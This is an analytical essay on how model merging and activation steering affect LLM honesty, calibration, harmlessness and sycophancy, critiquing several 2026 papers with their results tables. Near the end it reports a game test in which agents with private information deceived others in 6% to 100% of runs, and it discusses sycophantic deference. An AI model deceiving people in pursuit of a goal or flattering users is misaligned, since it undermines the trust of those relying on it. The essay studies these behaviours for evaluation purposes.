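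The headline comparison is a poor measure of honesty because Yang and colleagues average the relative gains in helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. On Llama, the average gain is 15.0% for RESM and 10.2% for the best data mixture. RESM gained 1.4% in helpfulness, 8.8% in honesty and 34.7% in harmlessness. The harmlessness gain comes entirely from answering more harmless prompts (69% instead of 27%), while the share of safe responses to harmful prompts fell from 91.2% to 89.9%. On Mistral, RESM also had the highest overall gain, at 3.4%, even though its honesty score fell slightly.

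Honesty was also fragile under staged training, in which each model was trained first for helpfulness and honesty, then for helpfulness and harmlessness, and finally for helpfulness alone. Llama's honesty score rose from 53.5 to 56.0 in the first stage, fell to 52.2 in the second, and ended at 53.2. Mistral's ended at 57.4, nearly five points below where it started. Merging usually left honesty even lower, with only three of the 12 existing methods beating the staged model's final score on Llama and only four on Mistral. RESM beat it on both, scoring 54.5 on Llama and 59.2 on Mistral. Only RESM and two of the existing methods beat the starting model on Llama, and none of those three did on Mistral.

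### Recovering calibration from the base model

Instruction tuning can damage calibration even when accuracy hardly changes. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* measures this with expected calibration error, which is the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy across groups of answers with similar confidence. A score of zero means perfect calibration. On a set of graduate-level science questions, instruction tuning raised the Gemma 3 models' average confidence from around 40% to over 90%, with little change in accuracy.

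The table shows results for the paper's merges of Gemma 3 12B with its base model as the share of instruction-tuned weights increases. Accuracy and calibration error come from a broad knowledge test, and a higher toxicity score means a safer model.

| Tuned share | Accuracy | Calibration error | Follows instructions | Toxicity safety score | Hazardous knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (base) | 42.4% | 0.02 | 19.4% | 43.2 | 56.2 |
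| 30% | 44.1% | 0.17 | 35.5% | 43.2 | 57.8 |
| 50% | 44.1% | 0.27 | 47.5% | 43.3 | 58.8 |
| 70% | 43.2% | 0.35 | 55.5% | 54.6 | 58.5 |
| 90% | 41.4% | 0.43 | 76.2% | 58.2 | 58.3 |
| 100% | 39.8% | 0.53 | 77.1% | 86.4 | 56.4 |

An equal merge halves the calibration error and is more accurate than either parent, which is why the paper describes such merges as better on both counts. But it also loses almost 30 points of instruction following, and its toxicity score returns to the base model's level. Even merging in 10% of the base weights removes about two-thirds of the improvement in the toxicity score, while removing only about a fifth of the calibration error that tuning added. On Qwen2.5 7B, the same 10% lowers the toxicity score from 82.8 to 58.1, below the base model's 60.3.

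Other models can recover calibration with less base weight. Merging Llama 3.1 8B with 10% base weights cut its calibration error on a set of reasoning problems from 0.198 to 0.074 without reducing accuracy. The paper's safety check covers only Gemma and Qwen, so we don't know how this merge affected toxicity.

The paper's results don't support its argument that a merge is at least as safe as the base model. All nine Qwen merges had lower toxicity scores than the base, by 1.0 to 2.5 points. All nine Gemma merges scored higher than the base on hazardous knowledge, by 1.0 to 2.6 points. These differences are small, and nine merges of the same two models aren't independent tests.

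Part of the rise in hazardous knowledge may come from the same improvement that raised accuracy on other tests. A merged model with slightly more knowledge than the base and much better instruction following could be more useful to someone with a harmful request, unless it also refuses such requests. Neither safety test measures refusal. The toxicity test may also not be sensitive enough to compare these models, since Gemma's score changes by no more than 0.1 points between the base and the equal merge.

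A developer who only wants better calibration can use a simpler method, temperature scaling. It divides all the logits by one number, chosen using questions with known answers, to make the probabilities less extreme. This doesn't change which token is most likely, so it can't improve accuracy, and a model that always picks the most likely token would keep all its refusals.

### Locating honesty in attention heads

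The methods so far combine whole models or whole task vectors. *Towards Multi-Value Alignment via Value Localization in LLMs* (Ma, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) looks for the attention heads in a single model that matter for each value, then adjusts several values at once. Attention heads are the separate units that make up the attention part of each layer.

To find the attention heads related to honesty, researchers ran true and false answers through a model and trained a simple classifier on each head's output. They kept the 15% of heads whose classifiers were most accurate, and did the same for harmlessness, helpfulness and three qualities of style. Suppressing Llama 3.1 8B's honesty heads cut its honesty score on TruthfulQA from 61% to 14%, whereas suppressing the same number of random heads cut it to about 40%.

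For each value, they then calculated the average difference between a head's output on good and bad examples, and added that difference as the model wrote. To steer towards all six values, they added the six differences with equal weights. The table shows the percentage of responses judged harmless and honest before and after combined steering, using 200 questions from each of two datasets.

| Model | Harmless, BeaverTails | Honest, BeaverTails | Harmless, HH-RLHF | Honest, HH-RLHF |
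|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 58 to 64 | 62 to 64 | 46 to 50 | 60 to 60 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 61 to 63 | 66 to 62 | 47 to 54 | 57 to 63 |
| Qwen3 8B | 66 to 60 | 68 to 70 | 70 to 66 | 74 to 82 |
| Qwen3 4B | 57 to 66 | 61 to 69 | 64 to 69 | 65 to 70 |
| Yi 1.5 9B | 55 to 57 | 61 to 63 | 62 to 63 | 67 to 68 |
| Yi 1.5 6B | 40 to 43 | 49 to 55 | 38 to 41 | 50 to 47 |

Honesty and harmlessness scores both rose in seven of the 12 comparisons. Qwen3 8B became more honest but less harmless on both datasets, which Ma, Jiang and colleagues attribute to trade-offs between values. But steering this model towards harmlessness alone didn't help either. Its score on a set of harmful requests fell from 58% to 57%. The harmlessness adjustment may not work on this model, which could explain the drop without any conflict with honesty.

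The paper also gives a theorem under which combined steering improves every value. It assumes that small adjustments have roughly linear effects, that each value depends on few heads, and that the values share few heads and rarely pull them in opposite directions. The last assumption about direction holds fairly well, since honesty and harmlessness are close to right angles in the heads they share (the average angle ranges from 87° to 94° across four models). But the two values share more heads than the theorem assumes. In Llama 3.1 8B, about 154 of the 1,024 heads are selected for each value, and honesty and harmlessness have 95 of these in common.

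The theorem also requires the total interference from other values to be small, and small individual effects can add up. Suppose steering for honesty alone raises the honesty score by 6 points, and each of the other five adjustments alone lowers it by 1.5. When all six are combined at one-sixth strength, the honesty adjustment adds 1 point and the other five together remove 1.25, so the score falls by 0.25.

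I also trust the honesty scores less than the harmlessness scores. The judge model saw only the answer, and nobody can check whether "Yes, in 1969" is true without knowing the question. On 50 responses per value, a human and three judge models agreed less on honesty (0.62 to 0.67) than on harmlessness (0.88), where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect.

### Direct tests of sycophancy and deception

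In *Training-Free Task Vectors for LLM Behavioral Control*, Perin, Boscaini and colleagues (2026) directly tested sycophancy after combining edits to a model. They made separate edits against three traits, which they call evil, hallucination and sycophancy, and subtracted these edits from the model's weights one at a time and together. Some edits were ordinary task vectors from fine-tuning. Others came from their own training-free method, which measures how a model's internal activity differs when it shows a trait and converts that difference into a weight change.

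They then instructed the edited models to show each trait, and a judge model scored how strongly the responses showed it. The table gives the results for Llama 3.1 8B. Lower trait scores are better, and accuracy on GSM8K mathematics problems is included as a check for general damage.

| Edits subtracted | Hallucination | Sycophancy | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.5 | 92.1 | 77.1% |
| Task vector for hallucination | 26.0 | – | 75.6% |
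| Task vector for sycophancy | – | 32.3 | 76.7% |
| Both of these task vectors | 24.8 | 6.7 | 71.7% |
| All three task vectors | 44.7 | 6.2 | 32.9% |
| All three training-free edits | 1.5 | 1.9 | 79.2% |

Two task vectors worked well together, but adding the third brought back much of the hallucination and more than halved the mathematics score. This probably happened because the combined edit was large enough to damage the model generally. A developer who tested only for sycophancy would have seen a slight improvement. The training-free edits combined without this damage on Llama, but on Qwen2.5 7B, combining all three lowered mathematics accuracy from 78.5% to 69.6%.

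Resisting an instruction to make things up is different from being truthful in ordinary use. Used alone, the training-free edit against hallucination cut Llama's score from 97.5 to 1.9 on the test that instructs the model to make things up, but raised its accuracy on multiple-choice TruthfulQA questions only from 37.6% to 39.2%. Perin and colleagues didn't repeat the TruthfulQA test with several edits combined.

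A model's explanation is honest about its reasoning, or faithful, if it reflects how the model reached its answer. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) merges adapters trained to improve different measures of faithfulness. Merged pairs generally did better than single adapters. The largest gains came from merging an adapter trained on a test that cuts the reasoning short with one trained on a test that replaces the reasoning with filler. An adapter trained on paraphrased reasoning seemed to change the weights in a different direction, and the paper suggests that merging it may act more like subtraction than addition.

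No published test appears to measure whether merging makes a model more likely to deceive others in pursuit of a goal, although suitable tests exist for unmerged models. In *Four Bridges* (2026), only one agent in a game has information about a deadly room. That agent behaved deceptively in 6% to 100% of runs, depending on the model. A developer could run the same game with a merged model and each of its parts.

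No one seems to have measured how sycophancy changes when a chat model is merged back towards its base model. Such a merge might make the model less likely to give in to objections, since that behaviour mostly appears after the base stage. There is less reason to expect it to reduce deference to claims in the prompt, which the base model already shows.
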